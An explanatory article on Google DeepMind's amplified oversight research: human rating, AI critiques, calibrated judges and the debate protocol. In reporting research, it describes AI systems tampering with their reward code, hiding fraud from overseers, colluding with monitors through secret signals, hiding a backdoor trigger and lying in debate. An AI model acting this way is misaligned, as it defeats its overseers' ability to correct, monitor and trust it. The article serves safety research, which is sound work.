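# Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind: using AI to help people judge AI

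## Why people struggle to judge the work of stronger models

Amplified oversight is Google DeepMind's name for methods in which AI systems help people judge AI outputs they could not assess well alone. This kind of research is more commonly called scalable oversight. For example, an AI assistant might look up evidence for a person checking facts, or two AI systems might argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, a method called debate. Google DeepMind pursues this research because developers train today's models largely on human judgements of which answers are good, and those judgements become less trustworthy as the models become more capable than the people judging them.

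### How human ratings become a training signal

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model often does not behave as a useful assistant should. On some tasks, software can check the answer (for example, by running tests on a computer program), and developers can reward the model when its answer passes. Most chatbot requests can't be checked this way. Developers could pay people to write good answers and train the model to imitate them, but Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that such demonstrations are somewhat costly and don't show how one response compares with another.

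Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Shah and colleagues credit to Christiano and colleagues (2017), takes advantage of this. The language model writes several responses to the same request, and a human rater picks the best one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each response a score that stands in for how much a rater would have liked it. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of response that score highly.

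Developers use a reward model mainly to save money. Their budget for raters is fixed, and a cheap approximation of the raters' judgement can score far more responses than the raters could read. Each human comparison also yields at most about one bit of information, however long the rater thought about it. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains on the raters' preferences without reinforcement learning. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that both methods depend on people judging AI outputs accurately.

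### What happens when raters reward the wrong thing

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict the raters' choices, including features that have nothing to do with quality. For example, reward models have a well-documented tendency to score longer responses higher even when they are no better. Shah and colleagues offer two explanations. Raters may have been rewarding informative answers, which also happened to be long, and the reward model learned to favour length. Alternatively, the raters themselves may prefer longer answers, particularly when they are tired, or when they cannot follow the content well enough to criticise it and fall back on assuming that longer is better. If the second explanation is right, the problem should get worse as the material gets harder.

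Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, may have a similar origin. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which a user asked a model to comment on an argument and said they liked or disliked it. The model's assessment agreed with the user's view 80% of the time. One plausible cause is that raters had given higher marks to responses that matched their own opinions, so the model was trained to detect a user's opinion and agree with it.

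These failures are mild, and a careful rater could catch many of them, but they belong to a larger class that Shah and colleagues call misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to cover any reason for an output that lies inside the system or its training, whether or not the system could put that reason into words. They trace misalignment to two sources, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation.

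Specification gaming occurs when the reward or training data give a system an incentive that its designers did not want. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people already hold. This satisfies the literal request. People also exploit loopholes. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024), a Google DeepMind researcher who used to study how people learn to do this, describes a parent who asks to see nothing on the floor and comes back to find all the toys piled on the bed.

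Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but produces bad results in new situations. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes code for human programmers to review and is rewarded according to how many of its pull requests (proposed code changes) are deployed. During training, the goals "write good code" and "get pull requests deployed" lead to much the same behaviour. Later, the developers come to trust the system and give it more permissions and less supervision. If it has learned the second goal, it now gets large amounts of poor code deployed. The reward in this example is also flawed, so the example involves some specification gaming too.

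Shah and colleagues aim amplified oversight at specification gaming alone. Better judgement of each training example improves the model's incentives, but even perfect judgement of every example would not settle what the model does in a situation unlike any of them. For that, Google DeepMind relies on what it calls robust training, which widens the range of situations the model encounters before release.

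Poor judgement also does more damage than random error would. In another of the paper's scenarios, an AI system trades on the stock market. Training rewards it for making money and penalises it when someone catches it trading on inside information, so it learns to favour fraud that people can't detect. Similarly, the imaginary coding system learns to take shortcuts where its reviewers are unlikely to look. Some experimental evidence supports the worry that small lapses lead to larger ones. Shah and colleagues cite Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained AI systems in environments with opportunities for minor specification gaming, such as sycophancy. Those systems "occasionally" went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function, but this doesn't show that every sycophantic system will progress to sabotage.

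### The capability gap

In the cases so far, a rater who took enough care could have given the right mark. Judging is harder when the system has knowledge or skill that the rater lacks, a difference called the capability gap, because care is then not enough.

To illustrate the difficulty, Shah and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo's best-known move is Move 37, from its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Dragan and colleagues put the chance of anyone using that move at 1 in 10,000, and write that even Go experts did not realise how good it was when AlphaGo played it.

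If AlphaGo had learned from human ratings of individual moves, a panel of strong players might well have marked Move 37 as a mistake. A reward model would have learned to predict that rating, and training would have steered AlphaGo away from one of its best ideas. The panel would also have had trouble recognizing a bad move that looked deep. Even overseers acting in good faith can fail to tell a brilliant move from a blunder.

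The rules of Go determine who won, so a program can learn from the result without anyone judging the moves. A legal contract has no comparable result. Shah and colleagues consider a contract of several thousand pages written by an AI system, and observe that even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted. The lawyers may understand every clause but lack the time to read them all carefully, so rating the contract is about as hard for them as if they didn't understand it.

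In *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers described the problem as the point where people's ability to supervise models can no longer keep up with the models' ability to generate. She said ordinary alignment work assumes that people can more or less evaluate what a model does. That assumption fails beyond this point, which she expected, as of July 2024, in a "not-so-distant future".

On some tasks, AI raters are already more accurate than human raters. Jain and colleagues had people and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses for factual accuracy. Individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, and the AI rater, which could use a search engine, was right 87.7% of the time. The AI rater was built for fact-checking, while the human raters were members of an online research panel whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for skill at this task.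 The researchers scored both against answers from higher-quality human raters, so people still set the standard. But the comparison is fair for large-scale rating, which depends on people who are available in large numbers.

This pattern extends beyond fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers several domains and finds that AI often outperforms unaided human oversight. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect choice between their answers on every item would improve accuracy over the AI alone by at most 8.9 percentage points.

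Google DeepMind expects the gap between AI systems' abilities and those of their human overseers to widen. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would stop current methods from producing AI systems beyond human level, and they argue that supervision gets harder as the gap grows, especially when the systems work at machine scale and speed. They conclude that for sufficiently powerful systems the company cannot rely purely on human overseers and must use AI in the oversight itself. They leave open how badly ordinary feedback will fail. In their most optimistic case, current methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are largely sufficient, and in their most pessimistic, nobody can effectively oversee a superhuman system, even with help. Amplified oversight depends on the truth lying between these extremes, where people cannot judge the output unaided but can once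 an AI system has shown them where to look.

### Where the term came from

The earliest work that *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites for using AI to extend human judgement is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Amodei and colleagues. Reinforcement learning from human feedback followed in 2017 and made the quality of human ratings matter in practice. Several proposals for strengthening those ratings appeared in 2018. Irving and colleagues proposed debate. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining answers to easier questions. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses human feedback to train AI agents on simpler problems and then uses those agents to help with harder ones.

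Researchers grouped this work under the heading of scalable oversight, which can mean overseeing increasingly capable systems or, as Jain and colleagues explain in a footnote, overseeing a very large number of inputs. The two jobs call for different tools. A cheap automatic filter can screen a million conversations and still be useless on a single Move 37, while a slow procedure that gets Move 37 right may cost far too much to run a million times. Shah and colleagues introduced the term "amplified oversight" in 2024 for the problem of difficulty, and their 2025 paper treats volume as a separate problem for cheaper AI judges to handle.

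The name "amplified oversight" has only partly replaced "scalable oversight". Bridgers used the older name in the title of her July 2024 talk. That December, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues used both names in a post about their work, and in 2026 *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* still uses "amplified (or scalable) oversight".

Most of these researchers worked in what is now the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the team as the company's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. A smaller group, the Rater Assist Team, produced the studies of human raters. Its members were Vladimir Mikulik, Sophie Bridgers, Tian Huey Teh, Rishub Jain,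 Rory Greig and Lili Janzer.

The paper that Shah and colleagues published in April 2025 is the company's fullest account of where this research fits. It describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intend. Amplified oversight comes at the start of this process because the rest of the training depends on its judgements of which outputs are good or bad. The second line of defence, in case the first fails, is to restrict what the model can reach and monitor what it does, much as a security department would with an employee it does not trust. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar still called the paper the best place to read the team's overall vision. They described the aim of amplified oversight as letting weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training.

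## The oversight signal Google DeepMind wants and how it would be used

An oversight signal is the collection of judgements, of good and bad outputs, that developers use to train, evaluate or monitor a model. To improve those judgements with AI, Google DeepMind first needs to say what a good one would look like. Shah and colleagues answer by describing an ideal rater. For one request and the AI system's response to it, they want feedback as good as a person could give who:

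1. understood all the reasons why the system produced that response; and
2. had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision.

The first condition covers cases like Move 37, where experts did not know the system's reasons, and the second covers cases like the very long contract, where lawyers do not have enough time.

The standard is demanding, but feedback can meet it and still be wrong. A person who knew all of the system's reasons would still lack whatever information the system lacked, so they could approve something harmful that neither they nor the system could have foreseen.

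### From informed oversight to a single response

Shah and colleagues derive this standard from a broader principle they call informed oversight. Misalignment, in their sense, comes from reasons within the system or its training. Overseers could therefore rule it out if they knew everything the system "knew" when it produced its outputs and always judged correctly whether to endorse those outputs.

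Researchers can test whether a system "knows" something in this sense by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether some factor is influencing the output. If the probe succeeds, the system counts as knowing about the factor, even if it never mentions it when asked. Shah and colleagues compare this kind of knowledge to the unconscious biases that affect a person's decisions.

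They give the example of a system that draws up a plan with harmful side effects. The overseer asks it to describe the main ones. If the system answers honestly, the overseer learns about them. If it hides them, an overseer with full knowledge of its internal processing would see the dishonesty there. Nobody can yet inspect a large model that thoroughly, so informed oversight describes what would be enough but doesn't provide a way to get it.

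The principle does not cover every harm. If an AI system designs a new compound and cannot predict that it will be destructive, an overseer who knows everything the system knows cannot predict it either. Shah and colleagues class this as a mistake and rely on other precautions, such as testing and staged deployment.

Informed oversight covers everything a system does. Amplified oversight is a less ambitious goal that covers one input and one output at a time, so researchers can design a procedure that takes a request and a response and returns a judgement.

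### How a second AI system makes a long contract checkable

The central idea of amplified oversight is to use AI to bring out reasons that overseers would otherwise miss. In the contract example, one AI system writes the several thousand pages, and a second system, trained to point out flaws in legal contracts, flags a few lines as defective. The lawyer decides whether those lines really conflict with what the client wanted. If they do, developers can use the lawyer's verdict to penalise the first system.

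Suppose a clause on page 40 lets the client leave the deal with a month's notice, but a clause on page 2,300 imposes a ruinous fee for leaving. A lawyer reading from the beginning might take weeks to reach the second clause and might have forgotten the first by then. A lawyer shown both clauses together could confirm the conflict in minutes. The method depends on flaws being easier to recognise than to find.

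Other flaws are harder to handle this way. A few lines of text won't show that a contract leaves something out, or that many small concessions add up to a poor deal. The second system may also report no flaws. The lawyer then has to treat the lack of criticism as a sign of quality, which is reasonable only if the second system is good at finding flaws and its training gave it an incentive to report them.

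This is partly why Shah and colleagues distinguish amplified oversight from having an AI system explain its own output in terms a person can follow. An AI system can give a convincing explanation in bad faith. They want training protocols that give good reasons to expect people to judge outputs correctly, even outputs they can't understand directly.

### From automatic checks to a critique of the critique

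Most outputs do not need a second AI system. Shah and colleagues order the available methods from simplest to most complex, and developers move to the next one only when a simpler method fails.

The lowest steps are the ordinary training methods: good examples where they are easy to produce, automatic checks where a program can verify the answer, and human ratings for most other tasks.

Shah and colleagues compare the move from writing answers to rating them with the distinction between P and NP in complexity theory. P contains the problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check efficiently. Writing a good answer is like solving a problem, and rating an answer is like checking a solution. Some problems are outside NP, and by analogy there may be AI outputs that people can neither produce nor check.

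For those outputs, developers can show the rater an AI-written critique. Experiments that Shah and colleagues cite found that such critiques helped people notice more problems in summaries and more bugs in code. In Constitutional AI, a method published in 2022, an AI system instead criticises and revises responses according to rules that people write, and developers then train on the results. Human judgement enters mainly through the rules, so a badly specified rule can affect every response that the system revises.

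A critique helps only if the rater can tell whether it is right. In the imaginary contract above, the lawyer might accept that the exit fee is a flaw without knowing that a definition on page 3 exempts this client from it. Another AI system could critique the critique by pointing out the definition. Debate turns this exchange into a contest. The lawyer now has three short passages to compare and still doesn't need to read the rest of the contract.

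At each step, the method replaces a question that is too hard for people with one that they can hopefully answer. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that this is a hypothesis. The upper steps also take more work. AI systems have to build and refute arguments over several turns, and the judge has to reason about opposing cases, which takes more patience and attention than picking the better of two responses. There is little point in using these steps where ordinary rating works.

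The ladder also does not specify how much of the judging people should do themselves. Shah and colleagues expect humans to stay involved in training, evaluation and monitoring so that the results reflect human values, but they accept that people may delegate some judgements to the AI as they come to trust it more. They describe the exact form of human involvement as an open question.

### When the judge is biased

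Even if the ladder works perfectly and the lawyer faces one simple question about two clauses, the lawyer can still make a predictable mistake. Shah and colleagues accept that people may be systematically biased on fairly simple questions. Besides the preferences for long and agreeable answers, they list several biases known from psychology. People may give too much weight to what they read first or last. They also tend to agree with statements put to them, avoid risk, and discount the distant future.

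Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but a shared bias does not, so training can teach the AI system to exploit it. For example, a judge who favours the last speaker in a debate would reward that system whatever it argued.

Shah and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers can avoid situations in which they expect extreme bias, for example by having the two systems take turns speaking last. Alternatively, they can model how people's judgements differ from those they would endorse on reflection, and use that model to infer the considered rating from the biased one. An ambitious version would learn the model from data.

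Working backwards requires knowing which deviations are errors. If raters consistently prefer a cautious plan to a risky one with a higher expected payoff, their ratings could reflect either irrational risk aversion or a real preference for avoiding losses. Unlimited reflection would settle the question, but no experiment can provide it. Shah and colleagues also warn that new biases may become relevant as the rating task gets harder, so a correction that works on current ratings may not work on later ones.

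### Reasons that cannot be put into words

Amplified oversight mostly relies on AI systems producing arguments and explanations, but some of a system's reasons may not fit into either. Shah and colleagues mention behaviour that comes from statistical correlations in a large dataset, and concepts that a system can learn from experience but that have no short description in ordinary language.

A system might recommend a molecule because of a faint pattern across millions of past experiments, and be able to offer little justification beyond its record of being right. If the judge rejects the recommendation for lack of an argument, training will teach the system to suggest molecules that are easy to defend over molecules that work. If the judge accepts it on trust, a deceptive system could cite its record to win the same trust. In both cases the judge falls short of the ideal rater, who would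 understand the system's reason. Shah and colleagues say that oversight methods should be able to take such reasons into account, but their discussion of the problem includes no method that can.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might help by revealing reasons that the model cannot state or showing whether a stated reason was the real one. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues judged the field too young for such uses. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar reported that probes were part of Google's production defences against misuse. A probe that detects one kind of misuse is useful, but it does far less than recover all the reasons behind an answer.

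Shah and Farquhar place more weight on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. They accept that on easy tasks, where the model does not need this text, it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer. But they argue that on hard tasks that require a lot of reasoning, the model cannot get the right answer without the text, so the text has to contain the relevant information. Overseers could then read much of the model's deliberate reasoning. This would help less with the molecule example, where the reason is a pattern absorbed during training and the model may have no steps to write down. Shah and Farquhar are also preparing for future models that reason without readable text.

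Another response is weak-to-strong generalisation, which changes the training set-up so that a model learns the intended behaviour from flawed human supervision. Shah and colleagues prefer to improve the supervision, because they see no good theory yet of how to make a model generalise as intended.

The team has also studied Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early step for a result that comes much later, so an agent can learn to spend several steps setting up a trick. MONA optimises each step without regard to later rewards and relies on the overseer's approval of the step for foresight. Shah and Farquhar say this removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacks, even those the overseer could not have detected. The agent still has reason to carry out long plans if the overseer can recognise and forecast their benefits. MONA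 would therefore do little to encourage good long-term plans whose merits the overseer cannot see, which are the kind of output that amplified oversight is supposed to help overseers recognise.

### Spreading a few expensive judgements over many outputs

A procedure in which AI systems argue and an expert decides will be slow. In episode 45 of Filan's podcast AXRP, Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, said he expected even a successful form of amplified oversight to be "extraordinarily expensive". He divided the work into three parts: getting very good labels, using them to train the model, and making sure that the model generalises well.

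The second part is getting more information from each label. Shah and colleagues mention a 2023 project that got strong results in instruction training from only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which suggests that a small number of excellent judgements can help a lot. Raters can also give more information per judgement by correcting a response or criticising it in words. For a long task, they can give feedback on each step, so that the model learns which steps were good.

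This still won't cover everything a model does. Shah and colleagues think that a limited amount of expensive oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case, but they worry about rare failures, such as a model that behaves well throughout training and then acts differently once it has convincing evidence that its developers have released it. To look at far more cases, they would hand much of the oversight to a cheaper AI system. They call this system a judge, the same word they use for whoever decides a debate. It serves as a reward model during training and as a monitor after release.

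The lightweight judge will usually be less capable than the system it oversees and less accurate than amplified oversight. Its one advantage is that it can escalate difficult cases, while amplified oversight must deliver a verdict on whatever reaches it. Shah and colleagues describe a cascade in which the first filter catches nearly all the bad outputs along with many harmless ones, and slower, more precise systems sort through those outputs. Most of the effort then goes to actions that are both consequential and hard to understand.

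### Why the cheap judge has to know when it is unsure

The cascade works only if the judge escalates the right cases, so the judge must be calibrated. If it is, the most reliable oversight available would accept about 90% of the outputs that the judge rates as 90% likely to be acceptable.

Suppose a judge scores a million outputs, decides 980,000 of them with at least 99% confidence, and escalates the other 20,000. If it is well calibrated, at most about 9,800 of the 980,000 decisions will be wrong. If it is overconfident and only 95% of them are right, 49,000 will be wrong, and no expert will see those errors because the judge didn't escalate them. An underconfident judge would escalate far too many outputs and use up the expert review budget on easy cases.

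Training can produce calibration by itself. Many models are trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is lowest on average when a model outputs the true probabilities, so a model trained this way on the right kind of data tends to be calibrated on similar data. Judges built from general-purpose language models have no such guarantee, and Shah and colleagues describe these models as "spotty" at reporting their uncertainty. Researchers have had promising results from teaching models to state their confidence in words, checking whether a model's answers keep the same meaning under varied conditions, and estimating uncertainty from a model's internal activations.

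Calibration is an average over many cases, so even a well-calibrated judge can be confident and wrong on some outputs, and an intelligent system under oversight may learn to produce those outputs. Most methods for estimating uncertainty assume that the world does not adapt to the model making the predictions. That assumption fails here because training rewards the overseen system for outputs the judge rates highly. Some questions will also be so ambiguous that even the best human overseers are uncertain, and the judge should report that uncertainty too.

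### Whether the judge can be trusted

The judge could be misaligned as well as fallible, and ignore bad behaviour by the system it is supposed to oversee. Shah and colleagues call this collusion. One safeguard is to use the previous generation of AI, which developers have already aligned, to judge the next one, but this is only as strong as the older system's alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies the unverified alignment of overseer AIs as a core research gap, made worse by companies' rapidly growing use of AI for internal AI research.

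A dishonest judge can protect a particular kind of bad behaviour only by letting it through reliably, because flagging it even half the time would probably be enough for developers to train the behaviour away or catch it after release. Developers can therefore test the judge by planting failures in slightly altered real outputs and checking whether it reports them. The test could still miss a secret signal that the judge and the system it oversees had settled on, if no planted example contained that signal. Rewording outputs and removing irrelevant details before the judge sees them would make such a signal harder to send.

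The Singapore document warns that scalable oversight can make AI systems more capable as well as safer, and that it may increase risk if developers use it to build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor. This concern applies to Google DeepMind's plan because a better oversight signal also helps train a stronger model. The net effect on safety depends on how the company uses the improvement.

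### What better judgements leave to robust training

Better judgements address specification gaming but not goal misgeneralisation, which is left to robust training, the third part of Albanie's division. In robust training, developers search for unusual inputs on which the model might fail, get judgements of its behaviour on them, and train it on those judgements. The cheap judge helps find valuable inputs and score the model's responses.

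Developers may be unable to find some of the inputs that make a model misbehave. Shah and colleagues describe a deceptive model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of a very large number. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but developers cannot find them, so they cannot build the input that would expose the model. Even a perfect rater would not help, because there would be no bad output to rate. Researchers might instead create the internal activations that the model would have if it believed it had seen the factors, and train it to behave well in that state.

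Filan suggested, and Albanie agreed, that the methods for applying labels overlap with those for robust training, since both concern what to train on and how, and that better use of labels might help with either kind of failure.

Shah and colleagues recommend assessing the finished model with different techniques from those used to train it. When bad behaviour disappears after training against a judge, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways that the judge can't detect.

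### How the plan stood in 2026

In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar described a change in how their team works, but they did not revise this account. The team used to favour conceptual approaches that might extend to superintelligent systems, and it avoided the everyday problems of Gemini, Google's family of models. It now puts more effort into getting safety work into production and aligning current Gemini models, partly because near-future versions might drive AI research. Amplified oversight remains one of its research areas, and the group working on it puts most of its effort into experiments with forms of debate, which it had not yet published. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) invited applications across all the areas in the summary.

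Judging by the public record, AI monitoring is closer to everyday use than the high-quality judgements meant to support it, which remain experimental. Shah and Farquhar report that the team has worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring systems into AI agents that the company uses internally. Scalable oversight protocols, which are meant to produce the high-quality judgements, have made progress in limited settings. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which reports that progress, finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using them in production. Companies do not publish everything about how they train their models, so undocumented use is possible.

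Implementation may be an obstacle as well as accuracy. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Shah for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises Shah's view as that the hard part of safety work is implementation, more than ideas. Adding a safety feature to Gemini means working within hundreds of interacting constraints, and one change can affect the others unpredictably. A debate protocol that performed well in experiments would still have to fit into that system.

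## How debate works and why Google DeepMind favours it

The debate protocol comes from OpenAI, where Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described it as a game between two AI systems. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each one states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system won.
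5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (the game is "zero-sum"), and training makes each system more likely to win.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as picking the debater that said the most useful true thing. Usually one model plays both sides, which keeps the debaters evenly matched. Neither side has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer in step 2. A debater may also argue that nobody can settle the question, but it must defend that claim like any other. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the model's opening answer.

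Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska side points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply can reverse the verdict, so the debate continues until one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters do not list everything relevant to the choice. A debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

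A toy experiment in the same paper suggests that this commitment to an opening answer matters a great deal. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters chose in turn. When the six pixels were chosen at random instead, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but 74.4% when the liar could change which digit it argued for during the game. The debaters could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not misreport them, so the experiment left out most of the ways of lying that language allows.

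People could not judge every debate in a long training run, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts, much as a reward model predicts ratings.

### Checking one path out of 1,024

The complete case for an answer contains every argument for it, every reply to those arguments, every reply to the replies, and so on. These form a tree that soon becomes too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows a single path through it.

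Suppose an AI system, the proposer, adds up 1,024 invoices and reports a total of £512,000. The judge has no time to add them up. A second system, the challenger, says the total is wrong. The proposer now has to give one subtotal for the first 512 invoices and another for the rest. The judge checks that the two subtotals add up to £512,000, and the challenger picks the one it disputes. The proposer splits that subtotal in the same way. After ten splits, one invoice is left, and the judge looks at it.

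The tree has two branches at each of ten levels, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end points, but the judge has done only ten additions and read one invoice.

Now suppose the true total is £511,900, because the proposer counted a £500 invoice as £600. Two correct subtotals cannot add up to a wrong total, so whenever the proposer splits a false total, at least one of the subtotals is false. If the challenger always picks a false one, the debate ends at an invoice that the proposer misreported. If the original total was right, the proposer can give true subtotals at every split, and the challenger loses whichever ones it picks.

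A judge who checked one invoice at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the mistake. The debate's single path is much stronger evidence because the challenger chose it, and the challenger wins only by exposing an error. If a challenger that plays perfectly still loses, the judge knows the total is correct without having seen the other 1,023 invoices. But the challenger has to know which subtotal is false at each split. If it guesses every time, its chance of reaching the bad invoice is again 1 in 1,024. Dishonest debaters may be able to force such guessing with obfuscated arguments, which contain a false step that neither side can locate efficiently.

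Irving and colleagues compare debate with Go. A novice who cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good can ask another copy of the program for the best reply, then for the reply to that, and so on until the game ends and anyone can count the score. The quality of the first move depends on the whole tree of possible games, and one game between strong players is evidence about that tree.

### What the complexity result means

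To make the argument precise, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, *n*. A running time of *n*² or *n*³ qualifies, but 2ⁿ does not. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough definition of "efficient".

If H has to answer questions alone, it can handle the problems in P. If an AI system may give it a proposed solution *x* to check, it can handle the problems in NP. In symbols, the answer to a question *q* is yes when

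∃*x*: H(*q*, *x*) = 1,

which means that there is some *x* that makes H accept. With an opponent, the condition becomes

∃*x* ∀*y*: H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

The first debater now needs a statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y*. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula and lets the judge settle a class of problems at least as large as before.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect players covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A program could try every possible game, reusing the same memory each time, but this might take an extremely long time. PSPACE contains both P and NP. Most computer scientists believe it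 is much larger than either, though nobody has proved this.

The paper gives a larger version of the invoice debate, about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. There are about 10³⁰ numbers with up to 100 binary digits. The proposer states how many of them are prime, the challenger disputes the count for one half of the range, and after about 100 such splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

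A debate with polynomially many turns could still be far too long for a person to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how much of the transcript the judge has to inspect. It finds that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, there is a debate in which this amount grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size would add only a roughly fixed amount of reading.

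### The idealisations behind the result

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem holds under conditions that real training does not meet.

One condition is that the debaters play perfectly, with no limit on their computing power. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, object that "our AI systems are not optimal". The debaters that developers actually train may be unable to refute a lie that a perfect debater could. Revised protocols, beginning with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), reduce the computation that the honest side needs.

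The theorem also idealises the judge. For each problem in PSPACE, it guarantees that some suitable judge exists, but this judge is a program that never makes a mistake. A person may not be a suitable judge for the question at hand. Irving and colleagues expect that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. They leave it to experiments to find out whether people are above that threshold.

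Training also has to find perfect or nearly perfect strategies and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could prevent this. Both debaters learn to be honest and lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer need it. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

Questions that involve chance cause a further problem. For example, a debater simulating an economy could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. An opponent that challenges one step at a time would find nothing wrong.

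In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that the PSPACE result concerns the wrong kind of advantage. However capable AI becomes, it is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems, because it still runs on physical computers. Its advantage over people probably comes from facts and patterns that it has learned and they have not. A theory of debate should therefore explain how debaters learn the right answers, whereas most earlier work assumed that debaters already knew how the judge would decide.

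Debate looks somewhat less appealing when Lechner and colleagues treat it as a learning problem. They construct cases in which two opposing debaters never learn the right answers, but two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Errors by the judge can also greatly increase the number of mistakes. In some of their cases, the best learner makes *d* mistakes when the judge is always right, but the number grows in proportion to *d* × *k* when the judge gets *k* rounds wrong. If *d* is 10, then 20 bad verdicts could lead to on the order of 200 wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the correct answers, each bad round would add closer to one mistake. The researchers designed these as worst cases, and real debates may go better, but the results show that even a judge who is nearly always right may not be good enough.

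### Why lying has to be harder than refuting a lie

Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Shah and colleagues call it a key requirement that avoiding being caught in a lie be harder than refuting one. If this holds, any lie gives the opponent a chance to win, so a system trained to win does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Otherwise, training rewards skilful lying.

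In the invoice debate the claim is clearly true, provided the challenger can add. The proposer has to keep a false total consistent through ten splits, and the invoice at the end contradicts it. Irving and colleagues hoped the claim would also hold for debates in ordinary language, so they tried a game with human players. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to a judge who could not see the picture. Suppose the honest player says that a small patch is the cat's green eye. The other player can't admit this, and so claims it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. But grass would continue above or below the patch, so the liar needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. Irving and colleagues reported that players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie. However, they had played only informally, and the facts in dispute were all visible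 in one picture.

A liar has more ways to win a debate when the question is harder. A true refutation may depend on a premise that both debaters know but the judge refuses to believe. People also tend to judge arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion, so a liar can start from something the judge wants to hear. Other arguments combine many weak pieces of evidence, and an opponent can make the whole case look bad by attacking one of them. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if a debater has overstated it, but they add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

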